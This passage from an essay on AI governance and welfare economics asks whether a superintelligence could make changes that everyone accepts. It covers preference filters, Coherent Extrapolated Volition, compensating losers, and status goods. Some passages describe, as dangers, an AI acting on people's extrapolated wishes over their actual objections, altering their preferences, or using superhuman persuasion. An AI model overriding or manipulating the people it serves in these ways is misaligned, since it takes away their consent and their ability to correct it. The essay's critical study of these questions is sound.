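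Ruth's belief about the Sabbath also doesn't mention Sam. To protect him, the rule has to count a preference as being about Sam whenever satisfying it would change his life. But by that test, his wish to run a noisy saw counts as being about Ruth. The rule needs a way to decide whether carpentry on a Saturday is part of Sam's life or Ruth's, and Cederborg doesn't supply one. He acknowledges that it will often be unclear whether a proposed AI gives people the influence he has in mind.

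### Victims, animals and future people

Suppose Sam beats his apprentice, and Ruth wants someone to stop him. Harsanyi's filter counts her wish because it comes from goodwill. Dworkin's filter excludes it, but the apprentice's own wish not to be beaten counts in full because it is personal, so he doesn't need Ruth's concern to protect him. The case is harder for Cederborg's rule because Ruth's wish, though it expresses concern for the apprentice, is also about Sam, who doesn't approve. The same is true of the apprentice's own wish. If a preference had to pass the test for everyone it concerned, Sam could block any attempt to stop him. The rule therefore has to give the person being hurt priority over the person hurting him.

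The apprentice may also want Sam to go to prison as punishment, even if that would prevent no further beatings. Many people would call this wish a demand for justice, but Harsanyi's filter would exclude it if it came from resentment, and Cederborg's rule would exclude it unless Sam agreed or prison would do him good.

Animals have no vote, so under a unanimity rule they depend entirely on people who care about them. Dworkin's filter excludes that concern, so a plan that filled the world with factory farms could count as an improvement for everyone. The filter would also undermine some of the hopeful arguments, because they depend on external preferences. Bostrom and colleagues rely on rich people's slight generosity towards others, and moral trade relies on people caring about what others do.

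Harsanyi's first filter, which removes malicious preferences, would keep concern for animals, but it might be hard to apply. Cederborg imagines two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who say the same things in public. Todd wants animals not to suffer, while Jeff wants people to have the right morals and would want them punished if they understood factory farming and still ate meat. Applying the filter requires telling these motives apart, which can't be done from ordinary political debate.

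Future people are in the same position as animals. Harsanyi later came to exclude all external preferences, including kind ones. His 1992 paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* says that society should "certainly" leave out preferences about the distant future when it adds up utilities. If someone opposed a plan only because it would ruin the world in 500 years, their objection would not count.

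One could repair this by treating animals and future people as parties with their own interests. They would then not need anyone else's concern, just as the apprentice doesn't need Ruth's. But someone would have to speak for them, and each representative would hold a veto. The plan also affects which future people will exist, so it is unclear whom their representative would be speaking for.

### What people would want after reflection

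Another approach keeps every preference but corrects it first. Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference is for A, which he would choose if he knew the facts. Voorhoeve describes how the philosopher Richard Arneson combines this idea with Dworkin's. Arneson proposes that a person's welfare consists in getting what they would want for themselves if they were ideally rational.

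The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) took the idea much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposes that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In one example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI works out that a Fred who had become that person would be horrified by the plan, so it doesn't count the killing as something Fred wants. It can set the preference aside on the basis of Fred's own ideals, without an outsider having to label it as hostile.

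This procedure doesn't require everyone to agree. Yudkowsky asks for "coherence", meaning strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Under this standard, a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. He thought preventing something should take less agreement than steering humanity towards a particular future. But before he published the essay, he began to worry that such rules might make it impossible to improve the system without "unrealistic unanimity", so he no longer wanted to guarantee them a place in the initial design.

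He also refuses to build in a bill of rights or to filter out hatred, because he doesn't trust programmers to choose correctly for everyone. He admits this is risky. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. The only safeguard he allows is an off switch, possibly controlled by a "Last Judge" who can approve or reject the outcome after seeing it, but can't change it. He would start with the humans alive today and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, so animals would still depend on human concern.

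Reflection might well change Ruth's mind. If she objects to Sam's work because she thinks it causes floods, better information would probably remove her objection. If she is ashamed of her resentment, she may be like Fred. But Harsanyi points out that people with all the facts can still want different things, because their drives and experiences differ, sometimes by a lot. As with Bob, one person who kept an objection like Ruth's would prevent unanimity. Reflection might also convert Sam, and the AI would then close his workshop on Saturdays to satisfy a wish he doesn't actually have.

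Both neighbours would lose the right to refuse as their present selves. Yudkowsky recognises the danger of people claiming this kind of authority. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a helpful friend should accept that, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. But Ruth could not check the AI's prediction, and Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might reasonably answer her objections with complete silence.

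### Changing what people want

An AI could also try to change the real Ruth's preferences. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, observes that we can satisfy a preference either by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. She argues that the second method sometimes seems morally right. Hare similarly suggested pushing institutions to discourage harmful pleasures, in the hope that people's desires would follow. Chang objects that the case against persecution shouldn't depend on whether the persecutors can change, so Sam deserves protection even if nothing would ever change Ruth's preferences.

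If the AI may choose people's preferences as well as its plan, their consent is no longer evidence that the plan benefits them. For any plan x and baseline b, the AI can find preferences u′ for which u′(x) is greater than u′(b) and give them to everyone. Every plan would then pass, including one that made everyone a contented slave. Buchanan and Tullock treated people's agreement to a policy as evidence that it benefits them, since they could have refused. The AI could also make the neighbours agree either by giving Sam a love of the Sabbath or by making Ruth tolerant, and unanimity would not favour either solution.

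Asking for consent before the change avoids this problem. Harsanyi discusses a drug addict who has thought carefully about his habit and seeks medical help to break it. Removing the craving gives him what he already wants. Ruth might likewise be tired of resenting Sam and welcome a treatment that ended her resentment. But if she thinks losing her convictions would damn her, she will refuse the treatment as firmly as she refused the plan. Prior consent therefore helps only with people who already want to change.

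It isn't enough that Ruth would be happy afterwards. Harsanyi considers a man who dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. He wants caviar with a trained palate, but not with the palate he has. Likewise, Ruth might prefer the plan if she had different beliefs, but this doesn't mean she wants different beliefs.

Persuasion seems more acceptable than technology because Ruth can listen and still say no. That difference could disappear if the persuader were a superintelligence. One test is whether the AI could have talked her into the opposite view just as easily. If it could have made her hate Sam more, then her new tolerance reflects what the AI chose to argue for and is little evidence that the plan is good for her. If only true information and good arguments could have changed her mind, her consent means about as much as anyone's does.

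### Whether this is still unanimity

Under all of these proposals except change with prior consent, the AI may go ahead while the real Ruth objects, or after changing her so that she no longer objects. The result is not unanimity among actual people. Chang accepts this about his own filter, which excludes external preferences from his measure of welfare, but he still defines the Pareto principle by what people prefer all things considered.

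A defender can answer that the veto was meant to protect people from what a powerful actor might do to them. Ruth's veto over Sam's Saturdays gives her power over his life, and she doesn't need that power to protect her own. The same kind of veto would threaten her, because a neighbour who despised religion could block every plan under which she was free to pray. Yudkowsky recommends asking what advice you would give your enemies if they were building the AI. Ruth would surely tell militant atheists to ignore their own disapproval of her worship. If that is good advice for them, it is hard for her to reject it herself.

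This is a good argument that the filter is fair. It would probably persuade most believers, but it would not persuade all of them. Ruth may reply that her religion is true and the atheists' view is false, or she may care more about the Sabbath than about her own freedom. Buchanan and Tullock's version, in which people agree to the rules before they know which side they will be on, doesn't help, because Ruth already knows her side. The filter has to rest on a principle of equal respect that some people reject, and unanimity was appealing because it seemed to need no such principle.

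A filter also creates a practical problem, because the AI has to judge why Ruth refuses, which it doesn't have to know under a unanimity rule. It could mistake a well-founded fear about her own future for hostility towards Sam. Anyone whose objection it wrongly dismissed would have no veto left to correct the mistake.

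## Whether losers can be paid enough

Ruth would keep her veto if she were paid to drop her objection instead of having it discounted. Hopeful writers and critics first disagree about whether this could work for everyone. Drexler and Bostrom rely on the claim that a rich enough world could make up for nearly any loss. Cederborg's argument requires only that no payment can make up for a few losses.

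### Winners who could pay

In 1846 Britain repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive by taxing imports. People who bought bread gained, and landowners lost. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks wanted to judge such changes without weighing one person's happiness against another's. In 1939 each proposed counting a change as desirable if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, even if they never pay. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* reports that Kaldor considered whether the landowners should actually be compensated "a political question".

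A landlord who could veto the change would have wanted the compensation. An AI can still use the test to find promising changes, because if moving money costs nothing, a change that passes Kaldor's version becomes a Pareto improvement once the winners compensate the losers.

Without payment, a change that hurts everyone can pass the test, as Lozada (2021) points out. Suppose Ana and Ben each have one sack of wheat and one bale of cotton, and each would rather have one of each than three of either. A project raises the totals to three sacks and three bales, but leaves Ana with all the wheat and Ben with all the cotton. Both are worse off, yet the project passes because they could split the goods evenly and both be better off than before.

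In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky noticed that the test can approve a change and then approve undoing it. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses a small example by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, in which both people prefer one unit of each of two goods to two units of either.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 2 sacks of wheat | 1 bale of cotton |
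| After the project | 1 sack of wheat | 2 bales of cotton |

The project passes because Ben could give Ana a bale. She would then have one sack and one bale, which she prefers to two sacks, and he would still have the one bale he started with. But cancelling the project also passes. Ana would get her two sacks back and could give one to Ben. He would then have one of each, which he prefers to two bales, and she would still have the one sack that the project leaves her.

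Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if reversing it would fail the test. The economist Paul Samuelson wanted a stricter comparison of everything people could reach by redistribution before and after the change. Just and colleagues think the problem rarely matters in practice, because it arises only under unusual conditions, such as when people want less of some goods as they get richer. It also disappears if the winners really pay. Once Ben has handed over the bale, Ana has one sack and one bale. She would refuse to cancel the project, because that would return her to two sacks, which she likes less. A unanimity rule therefore avoids Scitovsky's problem, but only because it requires the payment that Kaldor left to politicians.

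### The price of a loss

Suppose that draining the marsh hurts Chloe in a way that lost income doesn't capture, because she loves fishing there. Let her welfare be ln c − h, where c is her consumption and h is the harm that remains whatever she buys. To leave her no worse off, the plan has to raise her consumption from c to a level c′ that satisfies

ln c′ − h ≥ ln c, which means c′ ≥ c × e^h.

The payment needed to make up for a loss therefore grows exponentially with the size of the loss, as it did when the payment was Bob's cake. If h is 3, Chloe needs 20 times her present consumption, and if h is 7, she needs about 1,100 times. These harms are enormous, since a harm of 3 is as bad for her as losing 95% of what she consumes, and a harm of 7 is as bad as losing 99.9%.

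After a thousandfold expansion of the economy, compensating someone for a harm of 3 would take only 2% of an equal share. A harm of 7 would take slightly more than a whole equal share, so the world could not compensate everyone for it, but compensating one person in ten would take only 11% of the economy. A harm of 10 would take 22,000 times a person's present consumption, so the world could compensate fewer than one person in twenty.

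The size of the payment depends heavily on who starts with the right to decide what happens to the marsh. If Ana and Ben had the right to drain it, Chloe would give up at most 95% of her consumption to avoid a harm of 3. If she has the right to keep it, as she does with a veto, she can demand 19 times her consumption on top of what she already has, which is 20 times the first sum. Economists call these sums the equivalent and compensating variations, and The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law says that a similar gap between them "should puzzle and disturb the reader".

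Logarithmic utility also assumes that welfare can rise without limit as consumption grows. Under a different formula, 1 − 1/c, where c = 1 is today's consumption, welfare always stays below 1. Someone at c = 1 can then gain almost 1 by getting richer, while someone at c = 1,000 can't gain more than 0.001, even by owning everything.

The table expresses each loss as an equally bad cut in consumption and gives the multiple of present consumption that would make up for the loss.

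| The loss is as bad as giving up | Price if utility is ln c | Price if utility is 1 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of consumption | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 40% | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 49% | 2 times | 26 times |
| 50% | 2 times | No amount is enough |
| 95% | 20 times | No amount is enough |

The two formulas give nearly the same results for small losses and completely different results for large ones. Under the bounded formula, halving a person's consumption lowers their welfare by 1/c, which is also the most that unlimited wealth could add. So no amount of money can make up for a loss that bad, whether the person is rich or poor. It is enough that Chloe loves the marsh a lot and that money eventually stops making her happier; the marsh doesn't have to be sacred to her in the psychologists' sense.

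Abundance makes payment cheap, but it also makes the money worth little to people who are already rich. In an economy a thousand times larger, doubling the consumption of someone still at c = 1 costs a thousandth of an equal share and gives them half of all the benefit that wealth can ever provide. Someone already at c = 1,000 would benefit very little from more money. If an AI made everybody rich and only afterwards proposed draining the marsh, it would have almost nothing left to offer Chloe. Payment would be worth far more to her if the AI proposed the growth and the draining together, so that she compared the whole package with her life before the growth.

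A superintelligence might be able to offer people something better than extra consumption, such as longer lives. Bostrom and colleagues think it could soon lead to technology that stops biological ageing from limiting human lifespan. If Chloe is at c = 1,000 with 40 years to live, extra consumption can add at most 0.04 to her lifetime welfare. Another 360 years would add about 360, assuming that a year at today's consumption is no worse than not being alive. Longer life therefore offers a way round the limit on what consumption can add, at least for people who want to live that long. But it works best for harms that fade. Chloe might get over the marsh in ten years, whereas Bob would have to spend four centuries under an AI he thinks unethical.

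### Paying people for risk

Building a superintelligence might also kill people who had no part in it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but still bears some of the risk. They argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. In their "Risk Compensation Principle", they urge policymakers to consider arranging payment for the risk itself, especially where the harm would be death and the victim could not be compensated afterwards.

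Suppose that, on the scale used above, the girl's life at present consumption is worth 5 more to her than death, and that building the AI kills her with probability p. If she survives, her welfare rises by G. The gamble leaves her no worse off in expectation if (1 − p)(5 + G) ≥ 5, so G must be at least 5p/(1 − p).

With logarithmic utility, making up for a 1% risk takes only a 5% rise in her consumption. A 10% risk takes a rise of about 75%, and a 50% risk takes 148 times as much consumption. A thousandfold gain would make up for any risk up to 58%. Few people would accept such a gamble for themselves, which is a reason to distrust logarithmic utility at these extremes. With the bounded formula, G can't exceed 1, so no increase in consumption would make up for a risk above 17%. Longer life could again raise the limit.

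The calculation leaves out her concern for anyone else. If the same accident would kill her family and end the human race, she may want far more money or refuse any amount. People also disagree about p, so someone who puts it at 30% will reject a payment that looks generous to someone who puts it at 1%, even if they value their lives equally.

The principle is weaker than a unanimity rule because it entitles the girl to a fair share but doesn't let her refuse the risk. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that applying it too strictly would discourage useful experiments if inventors had to pay for every risk they imposed but earned nothing from the wider benefits.

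### Whether the winners from AI could pay

Most economic work on compensating people who lose from AI concerns falling wages. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) ask when progress in AI can be a Pareto improvement, which makes some people better off and no one worse off. They find that it depends on how well markets and taxes work.

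In the ideal case, as in the earlier insurance argument, people agree to share before they know whether they will be workers or innovators, so a contract obliges the winners to pay the losers. Compensation is then part of an efficient market rather than charity that interferes with it. But it is too late to buy such insurance now, because workers already know that they are workers, and the risk is real enough that the premium would hurt them.

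If redistribution costs nothing, governments can divide the larger output afterwards so that everybody gains. Korinek and Stiglitz stress that this division doesn't happen by itself, and they think the Luddites in England were rational to oppose textile machinery if nobody was going to compensate them.

Compensating losers is harder when redistribution is wasteful. Suppose AI gains its owners 80 and costs workers 50. If 40% of any transfer is lost to avoidance, administration and discouraged effort, the owners would have to give up 83 to deliver 50. No transfer could then make AI a Pareto improvement, even though the owners gain more than the workers lose. Abundance helps a lot here. If the owners gained 8,000, even a tax that wasted 99% of what it raised could cover the workers' loss.

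When markets work badly, even costless redistribution can fail to compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz's example is the improvement in farming around the start of the twentieth century. Crop prices collapsed, and farmers with falling incomes couldn't borrow the money to move to the cities. They also bought fewer manufactured goods, so city workers suffered too. On one interpretation, this helped cause the Great Depression. Korinek and Stiglitz don't think AI must have the same effect, and they expect flexible laws and institutions would make a Pareto improvement likely.

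However, their analysis treats workers and entrepreneurs as groups. If it covered every person individually, they write, "clear Pareto improvements in a strict sense will be very difficult to find". One entrepreneur loses when another has a better idea, and if she minds losing rank more than losing income, money may not compensate her. Most economists can reasonably leave such people to a safety net, but a unanimity rule gives each of them a veto.

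In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) calculate how large the payments between groups would have to be. In their model, AI replaces some workers, while others are needed to build it. As AI improves, the builders' wages rise faster than output and the replaceable workers' wages fall.

The table shows one simple version, in which the two groups are equally large, only the builders make AI, and other production depends equally on both kinds of work. Firms start to use AI when its productivity reaches 1, and all wages start at 100.

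| AI productivity | Replaceable workers' wage | Builders' wage | Tax on builders that keeps the other wage at 100 | Tax on builders that makes wages equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 16% | 48% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 49.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 50% |

The tax needed to prevent losses rises at first, then falls almost to nothing as the builders' gains grow to far exceed everyone else's losses. The tax needed to share the gains equally keeps rising. So as AI improves, it eventually becomes easier to leave nobody worse off, but not to give everyone an equal share. Compensating workers is hardest early on, when AI is good enough to cut their wages but has not yet made the economy very rich. The faster the transition to superintelligence, the shorter that period would be.

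Jackson and Kanik assume that people work just as much when taxes are high, so redistribution in their model wastes nothing. They also find that if a single company controls AI, its profits are at first smaller than the workers' losses, so the government has to tax the builders' wages as well as the profits to compensate the workers.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known plan to commit AI companies to pay. Companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those ever became extreme, for example more than 1% of world output. The money could support people whom AI has left unemployable. A binding promise is much better than compensation that could be paid but need not be, and companies might sign because they probably won't have to pay. But workers could lose their wages long before any company earned that much, and the clause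 doesn't settle how much each loser would get.

Instead of compensating losers, governments might prevent the loss by encouraging inventions that raise the demand for labour, an approach Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) study in *Steering Technological Progress*. Steering is worth more where safety nets work badly. As technology makes labour less valuable, steering at first becomes more useful, but past a certain point the best policy shifts towards redistribution. In the long run, they would steer technology mainly towards human well-being and less towards making workers productive. Their earlier paper notes that jobs provide meaning as well as wages. Subsidising a job may therefore do more for a displaced worker than sending her the same money.

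### What the payer has to know

To compensate Chloe exactly, an AI has to know that the change makes her worse off, how her life would have gone without it, how much she minds, and what she would accept in return.

Korinek and Stiglitz give several reasons why nobody sells perfect insurance against new technology. It is hard to write a contract about something nobody has invented yet. The natural sellers would be the innovators, who know more than the workers about what is coming. And innovators who had to pay out all their profits to the insured would have little reason to work hard.

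A superintelligence would remove some of these obstacles. If the AI did most of the inventing and didn't work for profit, insurance couldn't weaken its incentives. It could also wait until an invention existed and then search the records for people whose incomes had fallen, so it wouldn't need a contract that covered every possibility in advance. However, it would know far more than the people it was compensating, and they would have to trust much of what it told them.

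Intelligence helps less with the baseline, which is how Chloe's life would have gone without superintelligence. She may believe that her fishing would have prospered, while the AI predicts that the fish would have died out. Nobody will ever observe that world, so no later event can prove either of them right.

She also has a reason to exaggerate. By claiming a harm of 4 instead of 3, she would raise her payment from 20 times her consumption to 55 times. People who heard about the payments might start fishing in marshes that the AI was about to drain, in order to qualify. An AI that could infer preferences from behaviour or brain scans might detect this, but many people would consider the inspection a further harm.

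Wealth can partly replace knowledge, because a payer who is unsure how much someone is owed can pay extra. Suppose utility is logarithmic, everybody suffers a harm of about 3, and the errors in the AI's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The AI would have to add a margin of 6.3 standard deviations to leave only about one of 8.2 billion people short, which would nearly double every payment. With a standard deviation of 0.5, payments would grow 24-fold, to almost 480 times present consumption, which a thousandfold expansion could still cover. With a standard deviation of 1, they would grow about 560-fold, which is more than that expansion could cover. If utility is bounded instead, adding a margin may be impossible.

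Very accurate knowledge is also dangerous, because a payer that knows the least Chloe would accept can offer her exactly that and keep the rest of the gain for others. Superhuman persuasion is another danger. To guard against it, Bostrom and colleagues suggest treating consent as valid only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" approved the transaction on the person's behalf. With such a guardian, Chloe's acceptance would again be some evidence that the payment was enough.

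### What happened when someone offered to pay

The United States set up Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to help workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The programme paid for retraining and supported their incomes while they studied. Officials had to decide in each case whether imports had caused the layoffs, so a worker whose job went to a machine didn't qualify.

The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications succeeded with similar workers whose applications happened to reach stricter investigators. Over ten years, those who got the help earned about $50,000 more in total, though their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Because both groups had been displaced, the comparison doesn't show whether anyone got back what they had lost. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, so newly displaced workers could no longer join it, while the trade agreements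 stayed in force.

Offers of money made Swiss residents less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked them whether they would accept the site, first without compensation and then with it. *Crowding-out* (Solving for Pattern, 2013), which describes their 1997 paper, reports that support fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in one survey of 305 people and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another of 206. The offers went as high as $8,700 per person, and larger offers won no more support than smaller ones.

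The usual explanation is that people had been willing to accept the site as a civic duty, and payment turned the duty into a business deal. In the price formula, the offer itself increases h. If h rises by 1, the payment has to be 2.7 times as large relative to present consumption, and a smaller one leaves the person less willing than before. This resembles the anger people felt when offered money over sacred values, but it can happen with people who have no absolute objection. Again, the sums were too small to show whether a fortune would have worked.

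In an actual vote, however, the community chosen for the site, which would have gained financially, supported a test tunnel there, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The surrounding canton of Nidwalden blocked it, with 57.5% against. In 1995, about five points fewer had opposed a plan that included the repository itself. The money evidently didn't put off most of the voters who stood to receive it. The project failed because the right to refuse it extended well beyond them, as it would under a worldwide unanimity rule.

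Switzerland has since chosen another site, in Stadel, near Zurich. In a survey for Nagra, the body responsible for the waste, 68% of people in the affected region accepted the repository (The Swiss Times, *68 percent of those affected accept deep geological repository in Stadel ZH*, 2024). *The most important questions and answers on the nuclear waste repository*, also in The Swiss Times, reports that the power companies expect to pay the region about 800 million francs and mentions forecasts that local property could lose up to a tenth of its value.

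The companies describe the money carefully. swissnuclear's *Settlements and compensation* presents it as voluntary recognition of the region's contribution to "a task for society as a whole". That wording may avoid the insult that Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's respondents seem to have felt, though nobody has tested this by asking similar people with and without the payment. Across the country, 71% accepted compensation as long as it wasn't "excessive". A superintelligence giving away fortunes could easily exceed that limit. Nearly a third of the people in the region still hadn't said yes.

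## Status and positional goods

Compensation works only if the payer has something the loser wants. A superintelligence could probably offer people money, health and extra years of life, but it couldn't give everyone a place in the top tenth of society.

The economist John Maynard Keynes saw this limit in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that people in progressive countries would live four to eight times as well within a century, and that the economic problem might then be close to solved. He distinguished absolute needs, such as food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". He thought absolute needs might soon be met, but relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living.

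In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch argued that rich societies would run into this exception more and more. Once most people had enough food and clothing, they would want houses in quiet suburbs, top jobs and unspoilt beaches, which growth could not provide for everybody. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of the book, compares the result to a circus crowd where one man stands on tiptoe to see better, and soon everyone is on tiptoe and nobody has a better view than before.

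Hirsch called such things positional goods but never clearly defined them. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. The economist Robert Frank later gave the term a different meaning, which most economists now use: a good whose value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. A seashore fits only Hirsch's definition, because its supply is limited but it would be just as pleasant if nobody else had one. A smart suit fits Frank's, because tailors can make more suits but can't make them all smarter than average. Tyssedal suggests calling Hirsch's kind "fixed supply goods", which leaves "positional" for goods whose value depends on others having less or ranking lower.

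### Why somebody has to move down

Suppose we rank N people by income, with 1 at the top. Their ranks add up to 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2, no matter who holds which rank or how rich they all are. Since the total can't change, any rise must come with an equal fall elsewhere, so every reordering demotes at least one person. Ties don't avoid this, because if the top two people become equal, each has rank 1.5 and the former leader has dropped half a rank. Perfect equality would give everyone the middle rank, which demotes everyone in the upper half.

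In a population that cared only about rank, no reordering could be a Pareto improvement. A unanimity rule would therefore preserve whatever order the baseline contained.

Suppose Nadia, a surgeon, earns more than 90% of the people in a country of 10 million. Machines learn to perform surgery better than she does, and the AI proposes a plan that makes everyone richer but leaves her at the 50th percentile. Four million people overtake her in income rank. If nothing else in the order changes, each of them rises one place and she falls four million, so the gains and losses in rank cancel.

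Whether money could make up for her fall depends on how much rank matters compared with income. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) estimates the effects of both, using Gallup surveys in which more than 90,000 people in 109 countries rated their lives on a scale up to 10. The two effects are hard to separate within one country, because people with higher incomes also rank higher. Comparing countries helps, because the same income can put someone near the top of a poor country and near the bottom of a rich one.

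Moving from the bottom to the top of the national ranking was associated with a rise of 0.97 points. Multiplying income by about 2.7 (a one-unit increase in its natural logarithm) was associated with a rise of only 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

On these figures, Nadia loses 0.4 × 0.97, or about 0.39 points, from her fall. To gain that much from income alone, she would need about 290 times her present income. A thousandfold expansion of the economy could make up for that fall, but not for one of more than about 49 percentile points.

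The estimate is very uncertain. At the top of the 95% confidence interval for the effect of income, slightly more than four times her income would be enough. The bottom of the interval is below zero, and at that value no amount of income would be enough. The data also compare different people and don't follow anyone who fell from the 90th percentile to the 50th, and falling may be worse than having always been in the middle.

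The calculation may also understate Nadia's prospects, because it holds national conditions such as health spending and unemployment constant, and a superintelligence could improve those. People in the richest quarter of countries rate their lives about two points higher than people in the poorest quarter, which is five times Nadia's loss. If she lives in a poor country, making it rich might more than make up for her fall.

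### Rank, shares and unique places

Nadia could mind falling relative to others because she cares about her rank or her share of the total, or because she wants something that only the richest can buy. These concerns rule out different plans. Suppose Ana earns £100,000 a year, Ben £50,000 and Chloe £10,000.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Ana's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life as it is today | £100,000 | £50,000 | £10,000 | 63% |
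| Multiply every income by 1,000 | £100 million | £50 million | £10 million | 63% |
| Keep the order but narrow the gaps | £100 million | £90 million | £80 million | 37% |

If Ana cares about rank and wealth, she gains from either plan, because she stays first and gets richer. If she cares only about her share, she will reject the plan that narrows the gaps, even though it would make her as rich as the other plan would. Shares always add up to 100%, so people who cared about nothing else could never all agree to change them. They would be indifferent to multiplying every income by 1,000.

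Most people presumably care about both their own income and how it compares with other people's. We can write their welfare as ln y − β ln ȳ, where y is a person's own income, ȳ is the average income of the others, and β is how much the comparison matters. If everyone's income grows by a factor g, each person gains (1 − β) ln g, which is positive as long as β is below 1. If the others' incomes grow a thousandfold, a person's own income must grow by a factor of 1,000^β to avoid a loss in welfare, which is tenfold if β is one third and about 500-fold if β is 0.9.

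People can compete for unique places without caring about status. Suppose all three want the only cottage on the headland for its view, and Ana can outbid the others. If every income rises a thousandfold, the price will rise too, and she will still get the cottage. But if a plan makes Ben richer than Ana, she may lose the cottage to him, even if she doesn't care how she compares with anyone. Tyssedal regards this as Hirsch's neglected insight. People will work longer hours to outbid each other, or collect more qualifications for the same few jobs, even if none of them cares about status.

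These conflicts are easier to settle than conflicts over rank. If Ana already owns the cottage, she can keep it until somebody offers a price she likes, and only people who had hoped to buy it would be worse off. An AI could also provide substitutes. As Tyssedal notes, a limited supply matters little if something equally good is available. A new stretch of coast might satisfy someone who wants a sea view, but not someone who wants the beach where her parents met.

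Hirsch may also have counted too many things as fixed in supply. *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016) points out that although only 500 people can run Fortune 500 companies, the number of companies, and of good jobs in them, can grow. This is a fair reply about past growth, but it would be less convincing if machines did most of the good jobs.

If nobody owns a scarce good, everyone could receive an equal right to it. Hirsch's son Donald, in a reflection in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, considers giving each Londoner the same allowance of road space and letting people trade it. He expects poorer people would sell much of theirs. They would sell by choice, but people who drive a lot would have to buy extra allowance for driving that needs none today, so they could veto the scheme unless somebody compensated them.

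### How much people care

In 1998 the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey that asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, the respondent would earn $50,000 a year and others $25,000. In the other, the respondent would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% turned down the richer world, where everyone would earn more but they would earn less than others.

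In the formula above, choosing the poorer world means that β is more than one third. A person with a β of one half would make that choice and still welcome growth that raised every income equally. The survey suggests that many people might veto a plan that lowered their relative position, but not that they would veto growth itself.

People also care about relative standing much more for some goods than for others. *Mea Culpa*, the economist Robin Hanson's summary of this research, reports that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in the 1998 survey and vacation time was the least. In a later survey by Solnick and Hemenway, health and safety were among the least positional. This helps the argument from abundance, because health, safety and free time are among the things a superintelligence would be expected to provide. A plan to make everyone more intelligent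 might meet more resistance from people who are proud of their intelligence. These are differences of degree, though, as *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* found that relative standing matters to people even for vacations and insurance, and that absolute levels matter even for cars and houses.

Hypothetical choices may exaggerate how much people care about relative income. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers design the survey, and that people's actual choices show more interest in real income. Migration supports this view, since many people leave countries where they rank fairly high for richer ones where they start near the bottom.

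Evidence from neighbourhoods is mixed. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2005) matched Americans' self-reported happiness to average earnings in their area. People with the same income were less happy where their neighbours earned more. He also found this when he followed the same people over time. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Luttmer (2005)* lists a sample of 8,944 people living in couples, areas of about 100,000 inhabitants, and a coefficient of −0.21 between the logarithm of local earnings and happiness.

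But *Where the streets have no name*, which used American census and tax data, found no effect of local incomes on well-being after accounting for a person's own income. It also found that, when asked whom they compare themselves with, people were much more likely to name family, friends, co-workers and people of their own age than people in their street or town. If this is typical, Nadia may compare herself mainly with other surgeons, who would fall with her.

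Nobody knows whether the steps on a happiness scale are equal, so a rise from 7 to 8 might be a bigger improvement than a rise from 4 to 5. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) examined whether unequal steps could reverse published findings. In one 2013 study it checked, the estimated effect of a person's own current income remained positive however the steps were spaced. But the estimated harm from other people's income, which was already weak, could become a benefit under some spacings.

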